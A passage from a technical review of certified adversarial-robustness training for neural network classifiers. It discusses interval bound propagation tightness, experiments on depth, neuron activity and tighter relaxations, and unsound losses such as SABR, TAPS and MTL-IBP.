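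The true range of outputs also widens as the radius grows, and IBP bounds a single ReLU exactly, so fast growth in the bounds does not necessarily mean error. The theorem explains why the pressure on the weights increases so steeply with the radius, and why propagating a smaller box, as SABR does, reduces that pressure more than proportionally.

### A theorem about tightness, and its reach

A smaller IBP box is not necessarily a tighter one. Mao and colleagues have a theorem that links IBP training to tightness itself, which they summarize as "IBP training increases tightness". It concerns deep linear networks. Let W* be the matrix that gives the optimal radii and W† the one that gives the IBP radii. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. Under the assumptions below,

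⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0 for every ε ≥ 0.

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients over all the weights. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the boxes cannot lower tightness. Therefore, from the same starting weights and with the same step size, a small step of IBP training leaves tightness at least as high as a step of standard training does, though tightness might fall in both cases. The theorem compares each radius only with zero, so it does not imply that a large radius raises tightness more than a small one.

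The assumptions are as follows:

- Every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- Every entry of W† is positive, and tightness has the same value τ for every input-output pair, both at the current weights and at nearby ones.
- In relative terms, each entry of W* is less sensitive to the weights than the same entry of W†. For some constant q below 1, ‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖/W*ᵢⱼ ≤ q‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ.
- The constant satisfies 2Mq(1 + q) ≤ 1 − q, where M is the largest row sum of W*.

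In the proof, the weights move in the direction that raises tightness fastest. Tightness is the ratio of W* to W†, and by the third assumption W* hardly changes, so most of the increase must come from a smaller W†. This shrinks the IBP radii, which reduces the extra loss. The network's scores also change, but by the fourth assumption this change is too small to undo the reduction.

These conditions are very restrictive. No score can exceed M, so if a network gives any class a score of 10, M must be at least 10 and q can be at most about 0.046. The third assumption also excludes the simplest case, an ordinary two-layer linear network in which training can change every weight. The derivative of an entry of either W* or W† with respect to one weight is then, up to sign, the other weight on the same path, so their gradients have the same length. Since W* is never larger than W†, its relative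 sensitivity is at least as great, and no q below 1 can satisfy the condition.

Deeper linear networks can satisfy it, because the derivatives then contain sums that may cancel, but Mao and colleagues report no value of q for a trained network. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks, which can reduce the radius by switching neurons off. The computer-checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but evidence that IBP training tightens real networks has to come from experiments.

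### The same radius with different losses

The most direct experiment varies the training loss and keeps the rest fixed. Mao and colleagues trained CNN3, a three-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and PGD, at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (about 13/255). Tightness barely changed with PGD, but with IBP and SABR it increased with the radius until it reached 0.98, which made the networks almost propagation invariant.

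The architecture, data and radii were the same, so the loss must have caused the difference in tightness. PGD also trains for robustness at each radius, so its result shows that training for robustness does not by itself make a network tight.

The networks with high tightness had much lower standard accuracy. Their certified accuracy was also lower at radii up to 0.005 (1.3/255), but it was higher from 0.01 (2.6/255) upwards because the networks were so much easier to verify. So even if tightness does reduce accuracy, it can be worthwhile at larger radii.

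The sweep does not show that tightness itself lowers accuracy, because the IBP loss changes many other properties of a network at the same time. Results from a four-layer network in the same paper suggest that the relationship is not simple. At 2/255, moving from PGD to SABR raised tightness from 0.001 to 0.182 and lowered standard accuracy from 81.2% to 75.6%. At 8/255, moving from SABR to IBP raised tightness only from 0.950 to 0.977, yet accuracy fell from 48.2% to 42.2%. Either small increases in tightness lower accuracy much more when tightness is already high, or something else causes much of the drop.

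### Depth and width

If the pressure for tightness restricts what a network can learn, it should also affect how well the network fits its training data. In Mao and colleagues' depth experiment, which used IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers, even though deeper networks can represent more functions and so should fit the data better. Tightness dropped rapidly up to that depth and rose afterwards.

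By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising the certified share, though by less and less, and gradually reduced tightness.

Because IBP was the verifier, looser interval bounds alone would have meant fewer certified images, so the better networks must have gained enough in other respects to make up for their looser bounds. Overfitting cannot explain the decline beyond 7 layers, because the images came from the training set.

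Mao and colleagues conclude that the deepest networks suffer from stronger regularization, which their higher tightness reflects. This is plausible, since a deeper network has more box growth to suppress. But the experiment varied depth directly and tightness only indirectly, and depth may make IBP training harder in other ways. In the fully connected MNIST networks, the fourfold widening also raised standard accuracy, from 85.70% to 90.31%, while tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803. Extra width adds capacity, which alone could explain that gain.

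### Where the gradients point

Müller and colleagues tested the conflict between the two terms more directly by comparing gradients. They trained one network with IBP and another with SABR on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, with SABR's boxes at a twentieth of that radius. For each network, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of its own training loss and the gradients of two other losses. A similarity of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

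| Similarity to the gradient of | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary loss | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| The adversarial loss | 0.80 | 0.91 |

A short step along the IBP gradient therefore still lowers the ordinary loss, but only 56% as fast as a step of the same length along the ordinary gradient. For SABR, the figure is 81%. This fits the idea that the radius term moves the weights away from values that give high accuracy.

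Part of this pull may come from robustness itself. The IBP gradient is much closer to the adversarial gradient than to the ordinary one, as we would expect if robustness and accuracy required different weights. The comparison also mixes two effects, because each loss was evaluated on the network trained with it. Computing both gradients at the same weights would show how much of the gap is due to the loss and how much to the network.

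### Neurons that switch off

A ReLU neuron that is off over the whole box outputs the interval [0, 0] and adds nothing to the radius of the next layer, so switching neurons off is an easy way to lower the IBP loss. Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training pushes neurons into this state, especially when the warm-up is short. They warned that too many inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity and block gradients, which makes the neurons hard to switch back on.

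Müller and colleagues counted neurons in each state on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaging over all layers and test images.

| | IBP | SABR | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at the unperturbed image | 26.2% | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| Off over the whole box | 73.2% | 62.0% | 19.3% |
| Unstable | 1.18% | 3.67% | 65.5% |

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that 35.79% of neurons were active in a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. SABR and PGD thus leave activity near that level, while IBP lowers it by about ten percentage points. Müller and colleagues take the lower activity as a sign that IBP regularizes more heavily.

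However, an average of 26% could arise in two ways. About three quarters of the neurons might never switch on, which would waste most of the network. Or each neuron might switch on for about a quarter of the images, so the network could still use all its neurons. Only the first case fits the warning about lost capacity.

Results on MNIST at ε = 0.1 are evidence against a simple link between inactive neurons and poor accuracy. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP and TAPS, a method that uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, produced more inactive neurons than IBP but were also more accurate. IBP reached 98.87% standard and 98.26% certified accuracy, TAPS 99.16% and 98.52%, and MTL-IBP 99.18% and 98.37%. Over three random seeds, MTL-IBP's average lead over IBP in certified accuracy was only 0.06 points, about the size of the variation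 between runs, but its lead in standard accuracy was clear.

The methods also used different settings. TAPS and MTL-IBP gave 30% of the weight to the ordinary loss, whereas IBP gave it none. The L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the network's weights, was five times as large for MTL-IBP as for IBP, and this may have reduced activity. It cannot explain the result for TAPS, whose L1 penalty was half of IBP's. These differences make it hard to say why the methods differ, but the results are still a counterexample because the networks with fewer active neurons were more accurate.

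Neuron activity may matter more at larger radii. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active at ε = 0.3 than at 0.1, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius. CTBench suggests that the benefit comes from being able to keep neurons active when the task requires it.

Shi and colleagues tried to change neuron activity directly. They penalized unbalanced neuron states during the warm-up and added batch normalization, which recenters and rescales the inputs to each layer, throughout the network. With these changes and their new initialization, IBP matched or beat earlier results in far fewer epochs. But batch normalization and the initialization also affect the width of the bounds, so the gain cannot be credited to neuron activity alone.

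### Changing the weight on the radius

If the radius term lowers accuracy, giving it less weight should help, even with the same interval bounds. The weighted sum that Gowal and colleagues minimized does this, since the ordinary loss in it decreases as the center margin grows and doesn't depend on the radius. Several later implementations of IBP dropped the ordinary loss after the warm-up or never included it.

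Kaulen and colleagues brought back the weight on the ordinary loss and tuned it with an automatic search. They found that IBP achieved better combinations of standard and certified accuracy when this weight was higher than in earlier work, often with longer warm-up and ramp-up phases. Some of the drop in accuracy that earlier papers attributed to IBP therefore came from poor tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP was among the best methods for users who put standard accuracy first. The search changed many settings together, but an analysis of its results ranked the weight on the ordinary loss among the most influential settings in every benchmark.

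*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) changes the radius term in the opposite direction, by adding a penalty on the width of the IBP bounds to an otherwise ordinary loss. Its regression networks replace a more computationally demanding model inside an optimization problem, which narrower bounds make easier to solve. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the test error stayed close to that of the unpenalized network and was sometimes lower, but larger weights increased it.

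These two interventions are better evidence of a cause than the gradient or neuron measurements because the researchers set the pressure on the radius, but they do not isolate the effect of tightness. A penalty on width can lower the IBP radius by shrinking the weights, which leaves tightness unchanged, or by removing paths that would cancel, which increases tightness. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to increase tightness while keeping the optimal box the same size.

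## Whether soundness or the interval method is to blame

The IBP loss is both sound and loose, so the poor accuracy of IBP-trained networks is not by itself evidence against soundness. The worst-case loss is also sound, so soundness alone does not make a loss penalize anything beyond what an attacker can do.

Giving up soundness would be the only remedy if no accurate networks had tight interval bounds and training on tighter sound bounds also failed. Theorems about what networks can represent are relevant to the first condition, and experiments with tighter bounds to the second.

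### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box in the region matches the function's true range to within that tolerance at both ends.

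A ReLU network can keep its interval bounds tight by clipping its output. For example, suppose a function equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], the true outputs fill [0, 1]. IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first network because it treats ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) as independent. For the second network it returns exactly [0, 1], because the inner ReLU caps the output at 1 and the outer one keeps it from falling below 0.

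The proof uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's IBP interval within the slice's height, so errors cannot grow. At most two slices at each end of the range contribute error.

Suppose a complete verifier can prove an accurate network robust on many images. According to Baader, Mirman and Vechev, there is another network that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify equally well. If training fails to find it, either the architecture was too small or the optimizer did not succeed. Interval bounds can therefore certify the functions we want, given a suitable network, but CNN7 may be too small to represent such a network. The number of grid points in their construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. *Floating-Point Neural Networks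 Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this kind of result to networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions and shows that no efficient general construction exists. If we could quickly convert any network into one with tight interval bounds, a single IBP pass would give the original network's range of outputs. But estimating that range is harder than NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Any other bounding method with this precision would face the same obstacle, so it is not specific to intervals. The hardness result also concerns arbitrary networks, whereas training only has to succeed on the data at hand.

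### Limits on interval proofs

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict universal approximation. It concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbors. A classifier can be robust at all three points for every radius below 1, but no ReLU network allows IBP to prove this for every such radius. The network's score would have to be zero at exactly −1 and 1, and IBP's output then includes zero for some box strictly between them.

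The two theorems are compatible because they fix the radius at different stages. If we first choose a radius of 0.99, universal approximation guarantees a network that IBP can certify at that radius, but a radius of 0.999 may need a different network. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but researchers measure that gap at one fixed radius, where the theorem allows a perfect network as long as images of different classes are more than twice the radius apart.

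Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. Suppose points spaced 2 apart alternate between two classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each of them. IBP then cannot certify ⌈2/ε⌉ + 5 such points at radius ε. For ε = 0.5, that is nine points, even though some network with one hidden layer is robust at all of them. This limit does not apply to the networks in certified training, which are deeper and have a second ReLU layer to clip the output of the first.

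Tighter relaxations also have limits if we demand exact bounds on every box. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that relaxations treating each ReLU separately can't be exact for max(x, y), no matter which ReLU network computes it. One such network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1, but linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2.

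More precise methods can be exact for more of the piecewise linear functions of one variable. IBP can be exact for those that only rise or only fall, CROWN can also be exact for convex ones, and methods that relax several neurons jointly can be exact for all of them. All these methods are sound, so the differences are due to precision alone. Baader, Müller and colleagues infer that training on tighter bounds could produce better networks if the optimizer could find them.

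### When IBP training provably converges

Existence theorems don't show that gradient descent finds the right weights. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it does in one simplified case. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights and two classes, where only the first layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and ε is small enough, then with high probability IBP training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example. So loose bounds at the start of training don't always prevent a network from fitting its data.

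The theorem covers only tiny radii. With d input dimensions and n training examples, the largest permitted ε has d^2.5 n³ in its denominator. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions and 50,000 training images, so this factor is about 6.5 × 10²², and even ε = 2/255 is far too large for the theorem to apply. Above the permitted radius, the guarantee fails however wide the network is. Wang, Shi and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of IBP training, but it may only be a limitation of their proof.

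### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Training with tighter sound bounds tends to give lower certified accuracy, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. Yet tighter bounds should help if good networks exist but training on loose bounds misses them. The paper states as a theorem that if one bounding method is at least as tight as another on every network, the best certified accuracy it can reach is at least as high, because it certifies at least as many images on the looser method's best network.

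They compared IBP with four tighter methods:

- hBox tracks the relations between neurons exactly through stable ReLUs and falls back on plain intervals at unstable ones.
- DeepZ and CROWN are linear relaxations that differ in the lower line they choose for an unstable ReLU.
- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound.

They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with each method, then certified each network with the method used to train it. The score in the table reflects how many images a method certifies on an ordinary network over a range of radii, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

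| Bound | Score on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Since hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, its lower result must come from the training process. The pattern was similar on other data. Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP did best in five, and CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points in the sixth.

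### Jumps and curves in the bounds

Jovanović and colleagues trace the paradox to two properties of the bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity. A network with a single trainable weight, w, can illustrate both. Let the margin be 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, because the ReLU outputs zero at x = −1.

CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or the ReLU's input, x + w, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. When w is zero or negative, it uses zero, and the lower bound on the margin is 1. When w is positive, it uses x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, so the lower bound on the margin is w. As w rises past zero, this bound drops suddenly from 1 to almost 0.

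DeepZ gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here (1 + w)/2, so its bound on the margin is 1 + (1 + w)(w − 1)/2 = (1 + w²)/2.

| Lower limit on the margin | w = −0.5 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (exact here) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepZ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.625 |

IBP is exact in this example because there is only one hidden neuron. The linear methods are tighter than IBP on most larger networks, but they still show this behavior.

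At w = 0.1, a gradient step on the CROWN bound increases w, which improves the bound slightly. Reducing w to zero would improve the bound from 0.1 to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. DeepZ has no jumps, since its slope approaches 0 or 1 smoothly as a neuron becomes stable. But its bound is curved, and the gradient is zero at w = 0, where the bound is worst, so a gradient step there can't improve it.

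hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. If we subtract two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x + w), the difference is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as unrelated, and its lower limit on the difference approaches −2 as w rises towards 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, and the limit jumps to 0.

Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity by shifting the first-layer weights along the gradient and writing the bound as a ratio of two polynomials in the size of the shift. The sensitivity is the degree of these polynomials. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds are piecewise linear, and 2 in the DeepZ example. In larger networks, each unstable ReLU adds a slope with its own denominator, and summing many such terms raises the degree quickly. With three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, but this is an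 upper limit and does not measure how curved the loss of a real network is.

### Evidence that the jumps do harm

The comparison of five methods can only show a correlation, because the methods differ in many ways. In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues changed the jumps more directly. They widened the IBP interval before every ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. In other versions, the widening varied between zero and that amount in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bounds tighter on average but introduced jumps.

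With a maximum widening of 1, the version without jumps reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A coarse sawtooth raised this to 81.8%. A sawtooth 1,000 times as fine reached 57.0%, with wide variation between runs. The two sawtooth versions were about equally tight, so the additional jumps must have caused the difference.

Removing the jumps from existing methods was difficult. When Jovanović and colleagues made CROWN use x + w as its lower line for every unstable ReLU, the original jump disappeared but a new one appeared where neurons switch off. Using the same line for inactive neurons removed the new jump but made the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications the researchers tried beat IBP.

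Their main comparisons all used large radii (0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers). They also used small networks and did not use a stronger verifier for the final certificates. The paradox might depend on these conditions.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried to keep the tight bounds and remove the jumps. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

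smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and has shallower local minima. In the one-weight example, smoothing the CROWN bound with σ = 0.1 gives 0.54 at w = 0, 0.27 at w = 0.1 and 0.22 at w = 0.2. The gradient at w = 0.1 now points towards w = 0, where the bound is better.

The smoothed loss is not strictly sound, because an average over nearby weights can be lower than the worst-case loss at the weights themselves. But for each set of weights it samples, it uses a sound bound over the whole box, while SABR leaves out most of the box.

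Balauca and colleagues estimated the smoothed gradient in two ways. PGPE, which needs no gradients of the bound, compares the loss when random noise is added to the weights with the loss when the same noise is subtracted. It can detect jumps in the loss but needs many samples. A run with 256 samples took 304 GPU-hours on CNN3, a network with only a few thousand weights. The second method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy settings of the weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training.

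RGS cannot account for jumps, because ordinary gradients contain no information about them. At w = 0.1 in the example, the true gradient of the smoothed CROWN bound is about −1.6, but the average of the ordinary gradients is +0.84, which has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. If RGS improves training, it may not be because it removes jumps.

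On CNN3, smoothing with PGPE helped at small radii. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on CROWN bounds with PGPE reached 54.17% standard and 38.95% certified accuracy, compared with 48.05% and 37.69% for ordinary IBP training. At 8/255, CROWN with PGPE reached only 22.19% certified accuracy, compared with 25.72% for IBP. The largest gain came on a network smaller than CNN3, trained on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where PGPE raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for IBP.

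The results on CNN5, a larger network with 281,000 weights on CIFAR-10, are more informative because they include SABR and MTL-IBP, whose losses are unsound. Balauca and colleagues tuned both methods extensively for this network and certified every network with MN-BaB. The smoothed results in the table used RGS, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Training on CNN5 | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
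|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% | 41.05% | 29.12% |
| SABR | 66.73% | 52.11% | 43.30% | 29.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% | 44.53% | 29.62% |
| CROWN bounds | 65.43% | 53.16% | – | – |
| CROWN bounds, smoothed | 67.88% | 54.91% | 40.10% | 25.25% |
| CROWN bounds, smoothed, starting from IBP weights | – | – | 41.66% | 29.25% |

At 2/255, the paradox disappears even without smoothing. CROWN bounds beat IBP by 7.8 points in certified accuracy and 10.5 points in standard accuracy, and also beat SABR in certified accuracy. On CNN3 at the same radius and with the same verifier, IBP had led by about one point, so the change probably comes from the larger network. This fits the theory, because interval bound errors compound with depth.

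Smoothing then adds 1.75 points of certified accuracy, enough to beat MTL-IBP. It also beats MTL-IBP on a wider version of CNN5, by 59.34% to 56.36%, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255, by 19.73% to 18.07%. A training loss built from sound bounds does at least as well as the unsound alternatives on these networks and at these radii.

At 8/255, training on smoothed CROWN bounds gave about four points lower certified accuracy than IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that making a network certifiable at large radii requires stronger regularization than CROWN bounds provide. But attacks reduced the CROWN-trained network's accuracy to 25.93%, below the 29.12% that MN-BaB certified for the IBP network. The CROWN-trained network is therefore less robust, not just harder to verify.

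The run that started from IBP weights suggests that optimization is part of the problem. It used the same kind of bound as the run from scratch but reached 29.25%, so training from scratch had missed better weights. Its lead over IBP is only 0.13 points, which is too small to show that tighter bounds help at this radius.

Computation remains a serious obstacle at every radius. Balauca and colleagues found CROWN training too computationally demanding for CNN7, which has 17.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP can train CNN7 and reaches 63.24% certified accuracy at 2/255, higher than any result Balauca and colleagues obtained with CROWN bounds on smaller networks.

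### Building the bound into the network

Another way to get tight sound bounds is to restrict the network so that its outputs cannot change much. Here, a function is 1-Lipschitz if changing every input by at most ε changes the output by at most ε. One simple 1-Lipschitz neuron stores a reference point and returns the largest coordinate-wise difference between the input and that point. Stacking 1-Lipschitz layers gives a 1-Lipschitz network, however deep it is.

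Certification then takes one ordinary forward pass. Each class score can move by at most ε, so a margin can shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the network is guaranteed to be robust if every margin at the unperturbed image exceeds 16/255, or about 0.063.

SortNet is a network of this type. Each neuron sorts its incoming values and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Sorting lets the neuron respond to the largest or the median value, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.

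Whether SortNet or SABR has the higher certified accuracy depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues list 40.4% for SortNet and 35.1% for SABR at 8/255, but 56.9% for SortNet and 62.8% for SABR at 2/255.

SortNet combines a bound that is valid at every setting of the weights with high certified accuracy at a large radius, where CROWN training did badly. But SortNet differs from SABR in both architecture and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of soundness. SortNet's bound also comes from the structure of the network and holds whether or not the training loss is sound. Jovanović and colleagues note that related networks have their own optimization difficulties, so restricting the architecture does not make training easy.

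### Splitting the input during training

Dividing the box into smaller boxes can also make a sound loss tight. In the linear example from the first section, the margin is 3 + 2x₁, its true minimum is 1, and IBP gives −1. If we cut the range of x₂ into k equal parts and run IBP on each, the lowest bound is 1 − 2/k. With two parts it is 0, and with four it is 0.5, which proves the network robust. The weights and the interval method are unchanged and the bound is still sound, so the only drawback is the extra computation.

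This approach suits control problems, where a neural network steers a physical system such as a robot. To prove that the system settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function, whose value is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and must decrease at every time step throughout a region of states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN checks this decrease by bounding the change in the function over a box of states and splitting the box wherever the bound is inconclusive.

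Branch-and-bound training splits the domain into many small boxes during training and computes sound bounds on each one. Gradient descent then adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function where those bounds don't yet rule out a violation, which is possible because α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are differentiable.

Whether this is feasible depends on the number of dimensions. One of Li and colleagues' examples has a two-dimensional state, so cutting each dimension into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. For a CIFAR-10 image, cutting each of the 3,072 dimensions in half would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. Splitting only a few dimensions would be feasible but would usually leave most of the looseness in place.

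### How far soundness is at fault

The CNN5 results allow a rough estimate of how much soundness lowers certified accuracy on images. At 2/255, replacing the IBP loss with MTL-IBP's unsound loss raises certified accuracy by 8.5 points, while replacing it with a sound loss based on CROWN bounds raises it by 7.8 points. A sound loss can therefore achieve most of the improvement, so the looseness of intervals is mainly to blame.

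At 8/255, the unsound losses improve certified accuracy by at most 0.5 points over IBP, so soundness can't have lowered it much there. They also improve standard accuracy, by 3.5 points with MTL-IBP. No sound loss in these experiments matched that gain on the same network, but this may be because tight bounds are hard to optimize at large radii.

The case for unsound losses is thus mainly practical. Interval bounds are fast to compute and easy to optimize but too loose, while tighter sound bounds take a lot of compute and can be hard to optimize. Unsound losses such as SABR and MTL-IBP keep the interval calculation but reduce its influence, so they are fast enough to use on a network the size of CNN7. A sound bound that was tight, smooth and equally fast to compute would remove most of the reason to use them.

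## Unsound losses and what they approximate

Unsound losses combine two values that bracket the worst-case loss: the loss at an attack point, which may be too low, and the IBP loss, which is usually too high. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) observes that all recent state-of-the-art methods have IBP at their core. The methods differ in where they use the attack, which is also where each one's loss stops being a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

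### COLT and IBP-R

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, runs its attack inside the network. As De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe it, training proceeds in stages. At stage j, COLT freezes the first j layers and encloses their possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape that keeps some of the relations between neurons that a box loses. It then searches the zonotope for the point z with the highest loss and trains the remaining layers on it:

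loss at stage j = max L(remaining layers applied to z, y) over all z in the zonotope, plus a penalty on unstable ReLUs

COLT searches the zonotope with an attack instead of bounding the remaining layers over it. The attack may miss the worst point, so the resulting loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. COLT also estimates some of the zonotope's bounds with random projections.

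IBP-R, the method that the same paper proposes, never bounds the class scores at all. It adds a penalty to an adversarial loss:

loss = L(attack point in an enlarged box) + (ρ/2) Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

The sum runs over all ReLUs, [l, u] is the IBP interval of each one's input, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. For an unstable ReLU, −lu/2 is the area of the triangle that encloses its possible outputs in a linear relaxation. An interval of [−2, 2] gives an area of 2, while a stable ReLU contributes nothing. The enlarged box has at least 1.6 times the target radius, to make the network robust by a wide margin. IBP-R drops the penalty on images where the attack succeeds, since there is no robustness to verify there.

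### SABR: a small box around an attack point

SABR keeps the IBP loss but computes it on a small part of the input box. Müller and colleagues choose that part as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack over the full box.
2. Move the attack point towards the original image, if necessary, until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the full box.
3. Propagate this small box with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting lower limits on the margins.

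The SABR loss has the same formula as the IBP loss, ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), except that mᵢ is the lower bound on margin i over the small box. SABR becomes IBP training when λ = 1, because the small box is then the full box, and it becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

IBP's bound is valid inside the small box, but SABR loses the upper bound over the full box in its first two steps, because the bound doesn't cover inputs outside the small box. For a CIFAR-10 image and λ = 0.1, the small box fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full box's volume. It always contains the attack point, so the SABR loss is at least as high as the adversarial loss and can fall below the worst-case loss only when the attack has missed the worst point.

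The published version of SABR departs from this description on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues point out that it multiplies the intermediate bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU, which gives the attack more influence. The result is no longer a guaranteed bound, even for the small box.

### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS splits the network instead of the input region. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, propagate the full input box through the early layers with IBP and get a box of hidden values. They then attack the later layers within that box, once for each rival class, and use the lowest margins they find:

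TAPS loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m̂ᵢ)), where m̂ᵢ is the lowest margin that the attack on rival i finds in the hidden box

The attack on the later layers removes the guarantee because it may miss the true minimum and so make the loss too low. The hidden box makes the loss too high because it contains values that no allowed input produces. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS so that these errors would partly cancel.

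Running a separate attack for each rival deliberately keeps one source of overestimation. With the margins 1 + x and 1 − x in the earlier example, the two attacks find a margin of 0 at different inputs, so the loss is 1.10 instead of 0.76. Mao and colleagues prefer separate attacks because the network is robust exactly when every margin stays positive, and a single attack on the combined loss can end at a correctly classified point even when another point is misclassified. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 with one ReLU layer after the split, training with a single attack collapsed to 31.47% standard accuracy, while separate attacks reached 97.94%.

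COLT resembles TAPS but cannot train both parts of the network together, because no gradient passes from its attack point back to the bounds. TAPS supplies an artificial gradient. For a hidden value z in the interval [l, u], the lower end l receives the share

max(0, 1 − 2(z − l)/(u − l))

of the gradient at z, and the upper end gets a matching share. If the attack point is at l, all the gradient goes to l. A quarter of the way up, l gets half, and from the middle onwards it gets none. The early layers can then learn to produce boxes that harm the later layers less.

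Mao and colleagues train on the product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss and, by default, give the TAPS gradient five times the weight of the IBP gradient. They also combine TAPS with SABR in a method called STAPS, which sends only a small box through the early layers.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP: mixtures

De Palma and colleagues tried something simpler. They compute an attack point and an IBP bound over the full box, separately, and mix the results with an over-approximation coefficient α between 0 and 1. Write aᵢ for the margin at the attack point and mᵢ for IBP's lower limit. The three versions mix the margins, the losses and the logarithms of the losses:

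CC-IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α)aᵢ + αmᵢ]))

MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss

Exp-IBP = (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

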